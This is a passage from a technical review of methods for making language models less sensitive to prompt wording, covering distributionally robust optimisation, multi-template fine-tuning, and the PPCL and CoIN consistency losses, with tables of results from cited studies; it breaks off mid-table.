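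A *divergence ball* contains every distribution within a distance $\rho$ of the training distribution. The choice of distance determines the weights:

- With total variation, the adversary can move a share $\rho$ of the weight from the lowest losses to the highest, as in the table's second row.
- With KL divergence, the worst-case weights are proportional to $p_k\,e^{\ell_k/T}$, where $p_k$ is the original weight and $\ell_k$ the loss. A larger ball means a lower temperature $T$. The temperature of 0.5 in the table corresponds to a radius of about 0.30.
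- With the chi-square divergence, the worst-case loss is $\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho}\,\sigma$, the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation, as long as the radius is small enough to keep all the weights non-negative.

The chi-square version, applied to the wordings of one question, resembles a consistency loss because it penalises the spread between wordings. However, it acts only on the probability of the correct answer, so the probabilities of wrong answers can still differ between wordings.

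*Distributionally Robust Optimization via Generative Ambiguity Modeling* (2026) notes that some ambiguity sets admit only distributions with the same support as the training data. For example, a KL ball around five wordings can reweight them but cannot add a sixth. A Wasserstein ball, defined by how far inputs must move to turn one distribution into another, can include new inputs. For text, this usually leads back to perturbing embeddings.

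In *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2021) replaced the fixed set with a learned generator, a second language model trained alongside the classifier. The generator learns to give high probability to examples with high loss, while a KL penalty keeps it near the training data. The classifier never trains on the generator's text, because a poor generator would produce invalid examples. Instead, the method weights each original example by its current probability under the generator divided by its initial probability. The generator can therefore learn which kinds of wording are hard, but it can't add new ones to the training data. Michel and colleagues reported more robust models than comparable baselines in sentiment and toxicity classification.

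### When the set is too wide

A wide set protects against more shifts, but it also gives the adversary more ways to pick out noise. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues show this in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (2019) with six sentences, one of them ungrammatical and very rare. Ordinary training correctly gives the ungrammatical sentence a low probability, so its loss is high. CVaR over individual sentences puts more weight on high losses, and at a low enough $\alpha$ it pushes the model to make all six sentences equally likely.

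Topic CVaR changed the set to range over mixtures of topics instead of arbitrary sentences. It also measured each topic's loss relative to an estimate of the best achievable loss, so that a topic didn't gain weight just for being hard to predict. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 32 on reviews, and one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had 43. Training on the same mix of reviews and news with topic CVaR lowered the perplexity by 5.5 points.

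Both problems arise with paraphrases. Annotators found that 83% of the paraphrases from Yu's generator were faithful. At that rate, if errors were independent, 61% of questions with five paraphrases would have at least one unfaithful paraphrase. Unfaithful paraphrases tend to have high losses, so a worst-case objective would often select them. Averaging gives each of the five paraphrases only a fifth of the weight, which limits the damage from a bad one.

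A baseline would help with wordings that are faithful but vague. Suppose the lowest loss any model could reach is 1.1 on the wording with a loss of 1.2, and 0.1 on the wording with a loss of 0.9. The avoidable losses are then 0.1 and 0.8, so training should concentrate on the second wording. But a baseline is much harder to estimate for one paraphrase than for a topic with thousands of sentences.

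### Robust fine-tuning of language models

Most recent DRO work on language models concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a reward model on people's choices between answers and then trains the language model to earn high rewards. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) made both stages robust, and did the same for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. For each batch, their algorithm finds the worst-case weighting of the examples within a fixed total variation distance of equal weights, then takes a gradient step with those weights.

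The uncertainty set covers different weightings of answer comparisons in the reward stage and of prompts in the reinforcement-learning stage. Weight shifts only between different requests unless a batch contains several wordings of the same one. Mandal and colleagues trained models with 2 and 7 billion parameters on one preference dataset and tested them on others. Performance improved on average, most clearly on reasoning. Those tests change the task and subject matter, so they provide little evidence about paraphrase sensitivity.

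Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (DRTO), apply distributionally robust optimisation to parts of the model's own answers. DRTO splits each answer into at most eight spans, at tokens the model had given a probability below 0.05, and puts more weight on the spans with higher loss. It builds on RTO, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards individual tokens. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3-8B on mathematics and Qwen3-8B on programming.

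| Test | RTO | DRTO, chi-square | DRTO, KL | Supervised fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.2% | 78.7% | 77.3% | 61.4% |
| GSM8K, prompted to reason step by step | 74.4% | 79.5% | 77.4% | 64.8% |
| GSM8K in Spanish | 66.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% | 63.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 18.0% | 22.4% | 18.8% | 17.4% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.8% | 40.0% | 40.5% | 40.5% |

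In the headline results, the chi-square version gained 4.4 points on MATH-500 and the KL version gained 2.7 on LiveCodeBench, where plain supervised fine-tuning matched its score. The closest test to a rewording was a change in prompt format, on which the chi-square version gained 5.1 points, compared with 5.5 on the ordinary prompt. The similar gains suggest that the model became better at mathematics, not less sensitive to the prompt.

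It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the robust weights. Each result comes from a single training run. On mathematics, the DRTO runs also sampled more answers per round than the RTO baseline and used a weaker KL penalty. The radii were small too. In the five-wording example, they would raise the worst wording's weight from 20% to about 30% with chi-square and 25% with KL.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives clearer evidence that reweighting can help a weak group. Its groups are bins of mathematics problems. First-attempt accuracy on the worst group rose from 33.9% with ordinary reinforcement learning to 37.7% with a simple form of group DRO, although the weight became concentrated on about 12 groups. A version that corrects for noisy estimates kept about 24 groups active and reached 39.6%. Noise would probably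 be a greater problem for paraphrases of a single question, because each loss comes from one prompt.

Other methods use DRO to choose a prompt rather than train a model. *DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) searches for an instruction that does well under the worst distribution of test examples within a divergence ball. The search chooses the instruction's wording, while the uncertainty set contains distributions of examples. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) comes closer to the problem of user phrasing. It weights an existing pool of system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, to improve the worst results across groups and quality measures. This makes the system more robust to how people phrase questions but does not change the model's own sensitivity to phrasing.

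### Training with wordings as groups

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that trains a language model by group DRO with paraphrases as the groups. The mathematics has existed since at least *Reweighting Augmented Samples by Minimizing the Maximal Expected Loss* (2021), which gives each training example its own set of altered versions and minimises the worst weighted loss over that set. A penalty keeps the weights from moving too far from equal. If the altered versions were paraphrases, this would be the five-wording example applied to every question.

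The closest recent work is Tang and colleagues' study of image questions. Their ideal objective uses the worst-case distribution over all meaning-preserving changes to a prompt, and they describe each change as a group, as in group DRO. In training, they instead draw one of five templates, perturb the instruction's embeddings to lower the model's reward, and add a consistency loss between the perturbed and clean prompts. They also use a reward that distinguishes wrong answers from badly formatted ones. Fu and Barez similarly replaced the worst paraphrase with a latent perturbation.

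The table shows Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions, with the usual template and with templates drawn from a pool of up to 15.

| Training | Usual template | Varied templates | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One template | 44.2% | 41.9% | −2.3 |
| Five templates | 44.2% | 43.6% | −0.6 |
| One template, finer reward and adversary | 44.3% | 43.4% | −0.9 |
| Five templates and finer reward | 44.4% | 44.4% | 0.0 |
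| Five templates, finer reward and adversary | 44.5% | 45.1% | +0.6 |

Using five templates removed most of the drop without an adversary. Tang and colleagues treat changes within 1.5 points as inconclusive, so the remaining differences between the five-template versions are too small to interpret. They accept that the experiment doesn't show that either the finer reward or the adversary is necessary.

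Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, combine three ambiguity sets in a robust form of DPO. The sets allow for changes in the weights of groups, perturbations of the prompt's embeddings within a Wasserstein ball, and errors in some of the preference labels. The six groups are clusters of similar prompts and responses, not wordings, but one test replaces words in the prompts with synonyms. The table shows the share of answer pairs that each model ranked correctly.

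| Model | DPO, original → synonyms | TPO, original → synonyms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 86.87% → 83.17% | 86.95% → 85.47% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 78.60% → 77.38% | 79.69% → 80.34% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 88.75% → 87.81% | 90.57% → 89.14% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.24% → 86.20% | 90.55% → 91.05% |

TPO scored higher than DPO in every case, and on the smallest Qwen model it reduced the drop in accuracy caused by synonyms from 3.7 points to 1.5. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the drop grew from 0.9 points to 1.4, and the 3B Llama model had no drop to reduce. Much of TPO's benefit is therefore higher accuracy overall. Jian and Yang suggest paraphrasing as an extension.

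These studies show that reweighting can raise a weak group's score and that embedding perturbations sometimes help with synonyms. None of them compares emphasising the worst paraphrase with averaging over the same paraphrases, so they don't show which works better.

The benefit may also be modest when a large model can fit all its training data. Once its losses on the training wordings lie between 0.01 and 0.05, exponential weights at a temperature of 0.5 differ by at most about 8%, so the robust objective is almost the same as the average loss. Reweighting could matter more early in training, or when the model lacks the capacity or training time to learn every wording.

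## Which methods do best when trained on the same data?

Most of the results so far come from researchers who tested their own new method on data they chose, so the scores are not comparable across papers. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared plain cross-entropy, PPCL (which penalises divergence between answers) and CoIN (which contrasts hidden states) by training the same models on the same collection of tasks with each method. They used base models, which have had no instruction tuning, from the Qwen3 (0.6 and 8 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (1 and 8 billion) families. They trained all the weights of the two smaller models and used LoRA for the two larger ones.

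The 48 training datasets cover question answering, sentiment, summarisation, topic classification and paraphrase detection, with at most 10,240 examples from each. The 11 test datasets cover other tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, so the models faced new tasks as well as new templates. People wrote all the templates. The score is Rouge-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures the longest series of words that an answer shares, in order, with the correct one. Sadrieh and Štefánik computed it for each dataset's best and worst templates and for the average over all templates.

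### Four ways to fill a batch

Even with plain cross-entropy, a developer has to decide which prompts go into each *batch*, the group of prompts behind one update of the weights. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared four schedules:

- **Single template.** Each dataset has only one template, as in ordinary instruction tuning.
- **All shuffled.** Every example appears in every template, and the program mixes all the prompts at random.
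- **One template per batch.** All the prompts in a batch share a template, as in PAFT.
- **All templates together.** Every version of an example goes into the same batch. With eight templates and a batch of 256 prompts, that leaves room for only 32 different examples.

PPCL and CoIN can only use templates that share an answer string, and CoIN needs at least three of them per dataset. Going by the paper's template counts, that leaves 38 of the 48 datasets. The fairest baseline for the two added losses is therefore an extra run that shuffles only these shared-answer templates. The table gives the average score, then the score with the worst template.

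| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, four solved examples in the prompt | 0.457 / 0.296 | 0.192 / 0.056 | 0.660 / 0.469 | 0.375 / 0.211 |
| Single template | 0.514 / 0.308 | 0.479 / 0.210 | 0.634 / 0.416 | 0.639 / 0.519 |
| Single template, five epochs | 0.519 / 0.354 | 0.494 / 0.242 | – | – |
| All shuffled | 0.554 / 0.406 | 0.531 / 0.310 | 0.668 / 0.485 | 0.642 / 0.458 |
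| One template per batch | 0.563 / 0.449 | 0.534 / 0.363 | 0.653 / 0.462 | 0.645 / 0.493 |
| All templates together | 0.556 / 0.452 | 0.524 / 0.379 | 0.655 / 0.467 | 0.648 / 0.464 |
| Shared-answer templates, shuffled | 0.549 / 0.416 | 0.531 / 0.311 | 0.663 / 0.477 | 0.634 / 0.473 |
| PPCL | 0.521 / 0.368 | 0.531 / 0.316 | 0.659 / 0.480 | 0.649 / 0.470 |
| CoIN | 0.529 / 0.392 | 0.511 / 0.302 | 0.673 / 0.480 | 0.643 / 0.530 |

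Varied templates helped the small models most. With one template per batch, the worst-template score rose from 0.210 to 0.363 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.308 to 0.449 on Qwen3-0.6B. Multi-template runs make more updates because each example appears several times. The five-epoch run, with roughly as many updates, shows that extra training accounts for about a fifth of the gain on Llama and a third on Qwen.

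Sadrieh and Štefánik favour one template per batch, and attribute the weaker results of putting all templates together to conflicting gradients. Their scores only partly support this. On both small models, putting all templates together produced the highest worst-template score of any method. It was weaker with the best template, scoring 0.02 to 0.03 lower than one template per batch.

On Llama-3.1-8B, varied templates raised the average by less than a point and lowered the worst-template score from 0.519 to between 0.458 and 0.493. The researchers suggest that this model had little left to gain, because most of its improvement came in the first 1,000 updates.

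On Qwen3-8B, putting four solved examples in the prompt worked about as well as training. It beat training with one template per batch on the average, best-template and worst-template scores, though shuffling all the templates was slightly better. The solved examples came from the test tasks, which gave prompting an advantage over the trained models. On the other three models, prompting scored well below even single-template training. Much of that difference is probably due to answer format, because the untrained Llama models largely failed to follow the prompt's format.

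Sadrieh and Štefánik report a best-to-worst gap of 40–57% of performance, with the single-template baseline setting the upper end. Dividing each method's mean gap by its mean score gives about 56% for single-template training and 40–47% for the methods that use several templates. Training on several templates therefore reduced the relative gap by between a sixth and nearly a third.

### Where the added losses won

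The two losses did worse than the shuffled shared-answer templates on Qwen3-0.6B and were at best about level with them on Llama-3.2-1B. They did better on the 8B models. CoIN had the highest average of any method on Qwen3-8B, at 0.673, and the highest worst-template score on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.530, which was only 0.011 above single-template training. PPCL had the highest average on Llama-3.1-8B, by 0.001. Most of these leads are small.

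The significance tests resample test questions, not training runs, so they can't show whether such leads would recur in a new training run. Sadrieh's thesis, submitted in July 2026, gives a rough idea of how much scores can move. Sadrieh trained CoIN on the same models and datasets as the paper, with the same loss settings, but handled batches and checkpoints differently. CoIN's worst-template score on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.302 in the paper and 0.384 in the thesis, where it was the highest of any method on that model. A lead of one or two points is therefore weak evidence that a method is better.

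The thesis also isolates the effect of PPCL's consistency term better. Its PPCL run used the same templates and schedule as the run that combines all templates, so the two differ mainly in the added loss.

| Model | All templates together | With PPCL's consistency term |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.504 / 0.289 | 0.521 / 0.371 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.640 / 0.508 | 0.655 / 0.563 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.547 / 0.434 | 0.511 / 0.356 |
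| Qwen3-8B | 0.561 / 0.394 | 0.569 / 0.396 |

PPCL's consistency term raised the worst-template score by 5.5 to 8 points on the two Llama models, lowered it by 8 on Qwen3-0.6B, and made almost no difference on Qwen3-8B. PPCL and the baseline also used different learning rates on every model except Qwen3-8B. On Qwen3-0.6B, PPCL's rate was a third of the baseline's, which may explain part of the drop. Sadrieh calls PPCL the least reliable method in his study.

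Neither study tuned the added losses much beyond the learning rate. In the paper, Sadrieh and Štefánik tried four weights for PPCL's consistency term on the two small models. On Qwen3-0.6B, the average stayed between 0.495 and 0.509 for weights from 0.1 to 10 and fell to 0.353 at 100. They took CoIN's temperature and weight from Yan's experiments with Alpaca without tuning them. They also tested only one method per family, so their results provide little evidence about swarm distillation, Flip-Flop Consistency or agreement rewards. The evidence covers models of up to 8 billion parameters and comes mostly from tasks with short answers from a fixed set.

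### One template per batch, or everything shuffled?

Sadrieh's thesis recommends shuffling all the templates, which had the highest average score on three of the four models. The paper's first choice is to use one template per batch, with shuffling as a good alternative. The table averages each study's scores over the four models.

| Training | Paper: average | Paper: worst template | Thesis: average | Thesis: worst template |
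| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single template | 0.567 | 0.363 | 0.556 | 0.397 |
| All shuffled | 0.599 | 0.415 | 0.581 | 0.427 |
| One template per batch | 0.599 | 0.442 | 0.577 | 0.432 |
| All templates together | 0.596 | 0.441 | 0.563 | 0.406 |
| PPCL | 0.590 | 0.409 | 0.564 | 0.422 |
| CoIN | 0.589 | 0.426 | 0.573 | 0.434 |

The paper and the thesis recommend different schedules, but their results for the two are similar. The two schedules have equal averages in the paper and averages 0.004 apart in the thesis, and one template per batch has the higher worst-template score in both. The paper gives more weight to the worst case, and the thesis to the average. The results differ more for putting all templates together, which nearly ties for the lead in the paper but has the lowest worst-template score of the multi-template methods in the thesis.

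Several differences in setup could account for what remains:

- **Updates.** In the thesis, each batch comes from one dataset, and each update combines batches from several datasets. Even with one template per batch, an update therefore mixes templates from different tasks. The paper describes updates that contain only one template, so its schedules differ more sharply.
- **Templates.** The thesis trained every method on shared-answer templates only. The paper gave its plain schedules all the templates, and so ten more datasets.
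- **Checkpoints.** The thesis kept the checkpoint with the best validation score and stopped early when progress stalled, a step the paper does not mention. Checkpoint selection matters most for one template per batch, whose validation score on Llama-3.1-8B swung by up to ten points during the paper's training run.
- **Test and statistics.** Three test datasets had one template fewer in the thesis. Its significance threshold was also ten times stricter, so more methods counted as tied for the best.

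Sadrieh also advises caution about the thesis's results for Qwen3-8B. He trained the output layer of Llama-3.1-8B but not that of Qwen3-8B, and he suspects that this explains Qwen3-8B's odd behaviour. With all templates shuffled, Qwen3-8B averaged 0.599 in the thesis and 0.668 in the paper.

### The template that fails depends on the question

A best-to-worst gap computed over a whole dataset misses cases where different templates fail on different questions. Sadrieh measures how much it misses with the *interaction fraction*,

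$$\rho=1-\frac{\text{gap between best and worst template over the whole dataset}}{\text{average gap between best and worst template on each question}}.$$

If the same template is always best and the same one is always worst, the two gaps are equal and $\rho$ is 0. For the invented variable model in the first section, the gap over the whole test was 0 and the gap on each question was 100 points, so $\rho$ is 1.

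Averaged over the models and test datasets, the fraction was 54%. It was above 70% on ANLI (sentence inference) and WiC (word meaning), but 15% on HellaSwag, because a few templates did badly on nearly every question. The fraction fell as model size increased, from 66% to 41% in the Qwen models and from 57% to 53% in the Llama models. A model that guesses would also have a high fraction, because it would get different questions right with each template. Some of the high values may therefore reflect guessing on difficult tasks.

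When the interaction fraction is high, choosing a better template for the whole dataset solves only part of the problem. Sadrieh therefore also measured how much each question's score varied across templates, excluding questions the model got wrong with every template. The plain schedules, PPCL and CoIN did not reliably reduce this variance.

His own method, which changes how the training program combines gradients, did reduce it on the small models. The program computes a separate gradient for each template and then takes three steps:

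1. Discard 20% of the entries in each gradient. Prompt-TIES removes the smallest, while Prompt-DARE removes entries at random and scales up the rest.
2. For each weight in the model, find the direction, up or down, that has the larger total across templates.
3. Average only the entries that point in that direction.

Compared with ordinary averaging on the same batches, Prompt-TIES cut the variance from 0.119 to 0.067 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.111 to 0.056 on Qwen3-0.6B. Average scores fell by less than a point, and worst-template scores rose by about a point. So the method made answers to individual questions more consistent but helped the worst template only slightly. It can also make a model consistently wrong. Sadrieh examined six COPA questions on which the shuffled Llama model's answers had varied especially widely. Prompt-TIES gave the same answer with every template on four of them,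 and at least one of those four answers was wrong.

The advantage disappeared on the 8B models, which were trained with LoRA. It also nearly disappeared on the small models when they ranked answer options instead of writing answers, with variance falling only from 0.170 to 0.151 on Llama and from 0.064 to 0.063 on Qwen.

### How many templates are enough?

Sadrieh trained the two small models on increasing numbers of templates, shuffled together. The table gives the average score, then the worst-template score, on the unseen tasks.

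| Templates per training dataset | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen3-0.6B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.481 / 0.274 | 0.521 / 0.379 |
| 2 | 0.527 / 0.326 | 0.532 / 0.379 |
| 3 | 0.491 / 0.269 | 0.538 / 0.392 |
| 5.3 on average (shared answer only) | 0.522 / 0.309 | 0.548 / 0.441 |
| 6.3 on average (all) | 0.541 / 0.375 | 0.549 / 0.452 |

More templates generally helped, but Llama did worse with three than with two. Sadrieh attributes this to a poor third template, since Llama also did badly when trained on it alone. On new examples of the training tasks, most of the benefit came from the first few templates, which fits Wei's finding that about ten prompts are often enough. But models trained on more templates also received more updates, so the table overstates the effect of variety. The last row also includes the ten datasets that the row above leaves out.

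Sadrieh found that training on all the templates worked better than training on one template per dataset, whether that template was the best, the worst or picked at random. Sadrieh picked the best and worst template for each training dataset by the shuffled model's scores, and trained on each selection separately. On Llama-3.2-1B, the best templates averaged 0.449, less than the 0.494 for templates picked at random. On Qwen3-0.6B, the worst templates averaged 0.541, more than the 0.532 for the best.

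### Written answers and ranked options

Both Sadrieh studies also used log-likelihood scoring, which ranks the answer options by probability and so hides some sensitivity to wording. If a rewording lowers the correct option's share of the probability from 90% to 55% in a two-way choice, that option still ranks first, but a model that has to write its answer might begin with something else. In the thesis, the gap between the best and worst templates for Qwen3-8B with shuffled training was 0.283 for written answers and 0.070 for ranked options.

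Ranking also changes which methods score well. PPCL had the highest average and worst-template accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.587 and 0.487. The paper's ranking scores match the thesis's to four decimal places, so the two count as one result. On Qwen3-8B, all the methods in the paper's ranking comparison averaged between 0.496 and 0.498. Sadrieh attributes this to a ceiling effect, but guessing would score about 0.42 on these tasks. The model's written answers also scored much higher, so ranking seems to be a poor measure of what it can do.

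*When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) found the same contrast in each of eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. Accuracy varied more across prompt formats when the models wrote their answers than when they ranked options. For Gemma-2-9B, the standard deviation was about 0.16 for written answers and 0.015 for ranked options. Hua and colleagues found the opposite for the same Gemma model. Ranking was very unstable, while written answers were stable when a language model graded them.

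Grading explains part of this conflict. Seleznyov and colleagues required an exact match with the correct answer, and Rouge-L counts shared words, so either score can fall when a model gives the right answer in an unexpected form. Seleznyov's prompts also contained two solved examples in the same format as the question, which may have made the rankings more stable by showing the models what form of answer to give. When Sadrieh inspected his trained models' output, it appeared to follow the required format, so format errors probably matter less in his comparison.

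### Formatting changes and damaged instructions

Seleznyov and colleagues changed only the formatting of prompts: capital letters, spacing, separators and the labels of answer options. They tested eight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on 52 classification and multiple-choice tasks. Fine-tuning with LoRA on varied formats gave much higher accuracy than prompting with two solved examples. But it significantly narrowed the accuracy gap between the best and worst formats on only one model. It widened the gap on another and made no statistically significant difference on the other six.

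They also added PPCL's Jensen–Shannon term to the same kind of fine-tuning, which widened the gap and lowered accuracy on every model for which they report results. The consistency term might have failed in Sadrieh's experiments because the tasks were new, but that can't explain its failure here, since the test questions came from the training tasks. However, they trained for only one epoch on up to 1,000 examples per task, and the paper gives no sign that they tuned the term's weight.

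In both comparisons, PPCL's loss had no dependable advantage over cross-entropy on varied prompts, and fine-tuning improved accuracy more reliably than it reduced sensitivity. The comparisons used different baselines, which may explain why their results on varied prompts seem to conflict. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared against training on one template, and varied prompts greatly raised their small models' worst-template scores. Seleznyov and colleagues compared against an untrained model given solved examples and had no model trained on a single format.

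Batch calibration, which needs no training, was the most effective method in Seleznyov's main comparison. It averages the probability that a model gives each answer over many questions, then corrects for any answer the model favours overall. It raised accuracy on all eight models and significantly reduced the gap on six. It assumes that the correct answers are roughly balanced, and it lost its advantage when 90% of the questions had the same answer.

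Larger models were much more consistent. On ten of the tasks, the average gap was 3.2 points for GPT-4.1 and 4.5 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 16.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 19.0 for Qwen2.5-7B. On individual tasks, the gap still reached 8 to 10 points for the two large models. Taking a majority vote over several formats lowered their average gaps to 1.8 and 2.8 points.

*Enhancing LLM Robustness to Perturbed Instructions* (Agrawal, Alazraki and colleagues, 2025) studied instructions with misspelled or replaced words. An automatic search chose the changes that most reduced accuracy for Llama-3-8B and Flan-T5 on three classification tasks. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy.

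| Remedy | Replaced words | Misspellings | Average reduction in the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 17.4% | 7.7% | – |
| Voting over several repaired instructions | 13.0% | 3.7% | 33.3% |
| Training to match hidden states | 11.3% | 5.3% | 33.8% |
| Model repairs the instruction, up to five rounds | 12.5% | 1.5% | 44.3% |
| The same, after fine-tuning on repairs | 7.2% | 3.0% | 59.2% |

The matching method trained LoRA weights to bring the hidden states of the damaged and original instructions together at the middle layer, much as CREME does but without protecting the original states. It beat untrained repair on replaced words but did worse on misspellings. Agrawal and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on the tasks with damaged instructions, so they leave open whether matching hidden states beats plain cross-entropy. Repair also suits misspelled instructions better than faithful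 paraphrases, which have no errors to correct.

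## Why do the added losses not carry over to new wordings and tasks?

An added loss can fail because training leaves the penalised quantity unchanged, or because changing that quantity doesn't make the model more robust. Sadrieh and Štefánik examined the first possibility by measuring the arrangement of hidden states, which CoIN targets, and the divergence between output distributions, which PPCL targets. Sadrieh's thesis adds an experiment on the second possibility. The measurements in the paper and the thesis are identical to four decimal places, so they count as one set of evidence.

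The measurements cover familiar tasks, with new questions but templates from training, and unseen tasks, where both the task and the templates are new. The results therefore can't show which of the two changes causes a failure on an unseen task.

### CoIN separates requests too late

To measure what CoIN does, the researchers took the average cosine similarity between a question's hidden states under different templates and subtracted its average similarity to other questions. This difference, the separation, is 0 when wordings of the same question are on average no closer to each other than to different questions. They measured it after the last token of the correct answer, where CoIN applies its loss, and after the last token of the prompt. The table gives results on unseen tasks, with the highest value among the paper's other methods for comparison.

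| Model | CoIN, after the answer | Best other, after the answer | CoIN, after the prompt | Best other, after the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.779 | 0.016 | 0.210 | 0.260 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.790 | 0.003 | 0.123 | 0.132 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.757 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.063 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.736 | 0.063 | 0.051 | 0.022 |

Measured after the answer, CoIN's separation is 0.74–0.79, far above any other method's. Measured after the prompt, it is at most 0.03 better than the others, and on both Llama models it is worse than the best of them.

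Only the separation between hidden states after the prompt can help the model choose its answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at the last prompt token depends only on the prompt, and the model picks the first token of its answer from that state. The hidden state after the answer can be compared during training because the program supplies the correct answer, but in ordinary use the model reaches that state only after it has answered.

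CoIN's choice of examples also allows a shortcut. Its positive examples share the original's answer and its negative examples don't, so once the model has processed the answer, it can tell them apart by that alone. Suppose that on a balanced set of yes-or-no questions, every "yes" vector points one way and every "no" vector points the opposite way. Two wordings of a question then have a similarity of 1, and the average similarity to other questions is about 0, so the separation is about 1 even if the vectors contain nothing about the question. The measurements fit this explanation but don't prove it.

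The original evidence for alignment comes from Yan and colleagues, who plotted hidden states for 300 examples from a grammar task. They found that CoIN brought the states for altered instructions closer to those for the originals. But they took the states from the last output token, so the plot doesn't show whether the prompts were aligned before the model answered.

### PPCL's small advantage disappears

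For PPCL, the researchers measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the output distributions for different templates. The table gives the divergence for the first answer token, first on familiar tasks and then on unseen ones. Lower values mean closer agreement.

| Model | Single template | All shuffled | All templates together | PPCL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.109 → 0.070 | 0.032 → 0.084 | 0.026 → 0.081 | 0.024 → 0.088 |
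| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.114 → 0.085 | 0.025 → 0.068 | 0.025 → 0.058 | 0.021 → 0.062 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.126 → 0.096 | 0.031 → 0.095 | 0.030 → 0.080 | 0.036 → 0.102 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.145 → 0.090 | 0.057 → 0.070 | 0.063 → 0.070 | 0.056 → 0.069 |

On familiar tasks, PPCL had the lowest divergence of any method on both Llama models, but only by 6% and 16%. Cross-entropy on varied templates had already removed most of the divergence, so the added term could reduce it only a little further. On unseen tasks, PPCL had the highest divergence in the table on Llama-3.2-1B, and slightly higher divergence than putting all templates together on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen3-0.6B, its divergence was no lower than that of the plain multi-template methods, even on familiar tasks.

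Methods other than PPCL also lose agreement. On Llama-3.2-1B, every multi-template method had a higher divergence on unseen tasks than the single-template model, even though varied templates improved accuracy, so low divergence is a poor guide to which model is better. It also doesn't explain PPCL's successes, since in the thesis PPCL had the best score on its worst template on Llama-3.1-8B without having the lowest divergence on unseen tasks.

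Sadrieh and Štefánik conclude that both losses work in the training setting but fail to generalise. This seems to be only part of the problem, because the losses had little advantage over plain shuffling even on familiar tasks. In the thesis, PPCL beat shuffling on those tasks for only one of the four models, Llama-3.1-8B, with an average Rouge-L of 0.783 against 0.782. CoIN scored 0.03 to 0.06 lower than shuffling on all four.

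### Moving CoIN's loss to the prompt

To test whether better alignment makes a model more robust, Sadrieh used his measure of how much each question's score varies across templates. If a question has $K$ templates and the answer under template $k$ scores $s_k$, with mean $\bar s$, its variance is

$$v=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k-\bar s)^2.$$

*Conditional local variance* averages $v$ over the questions in each dataset, then over datasets. It leaves out any question on which no template reaches a Rouge-L of 0.375, since a model that always fails would otherwise look stable. If every answer scores 0 or 1 and a share $p$ are correct, $v$ equals $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when half the templates succeed and 0 when they all do.

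Sadrieh then compared seven multi-template methods on each of the four models. On unseen tasks, separation after the prompt had an average rank correlation of 0.38 with accuracy and 0.06 with conditional local variance. On familiar tasks, the correlations were 0.26 and −0.23. Separation after the answer, where CoIN does best, was associated with less stable answers; its correlation with variance was 0.60 on unseen tasks. These results suggested that CoIN might work if its loss acted on the prompt.

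He retrained the two small models with the same contrastive loss, applied at the last prompt token. Separation at that token rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama-3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3-0.6B. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on Llama and by 4.4 on Qwen. Conditional local variance stayed the same or got slightly worse, and both models remained less accurate than those trained with plain shuffling.

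If separation after the prompt caused the higher accuracy, training the model to increase it should have raised accuracy too. The correlation more likely had a common cause. Training that teaches the tasks well could both improve accuracy and bring different wordings together. The correlation was also weak evidence, at 0.38 with only seven methods per model. Poor transfer isn't the whole explanation either, because the alignment carried over to unseen tasks and still didn't help.

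One possible reason is that cosine similarity can miss a small difference that decides the answer. For example, if two wordings of a question have the vectors $(10,\,1)$ and $(10,\,-1)$, their cosine similarity is 0.98. A model that answers "yes" when the second number is positive and "no" when it is negative still gives them opposite answers.

The experiment covers two small models, and the thesis reports no separate tuning for the new version. The experiment is good evidence that applying CoIN's loss to the prompt isn't enough to make it effective, but other methods that align hidden states might still work.

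### Wordings that pull weights in different directions

Sadrieh and Štefánik also looked for conflicts between templates in ordinary training on varied templates. While training the two Llama models on all templates together, they computed a separate gradient for each template every 1,000 steps. The gradients of at least two templates had opposite signs for 57% of the trainable parameters in the 1B model and 64% in the 8B model. But the gradients' average cosine similarity was about 0.54, so overall they pointed in broadly similar directions.

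An invented example with three templates and five weights shows how both can be true. Each number is the change that one template's gradient would make to one weight.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 | Weight 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Template A | 5 | 3 | 2 | −1 | 3 |
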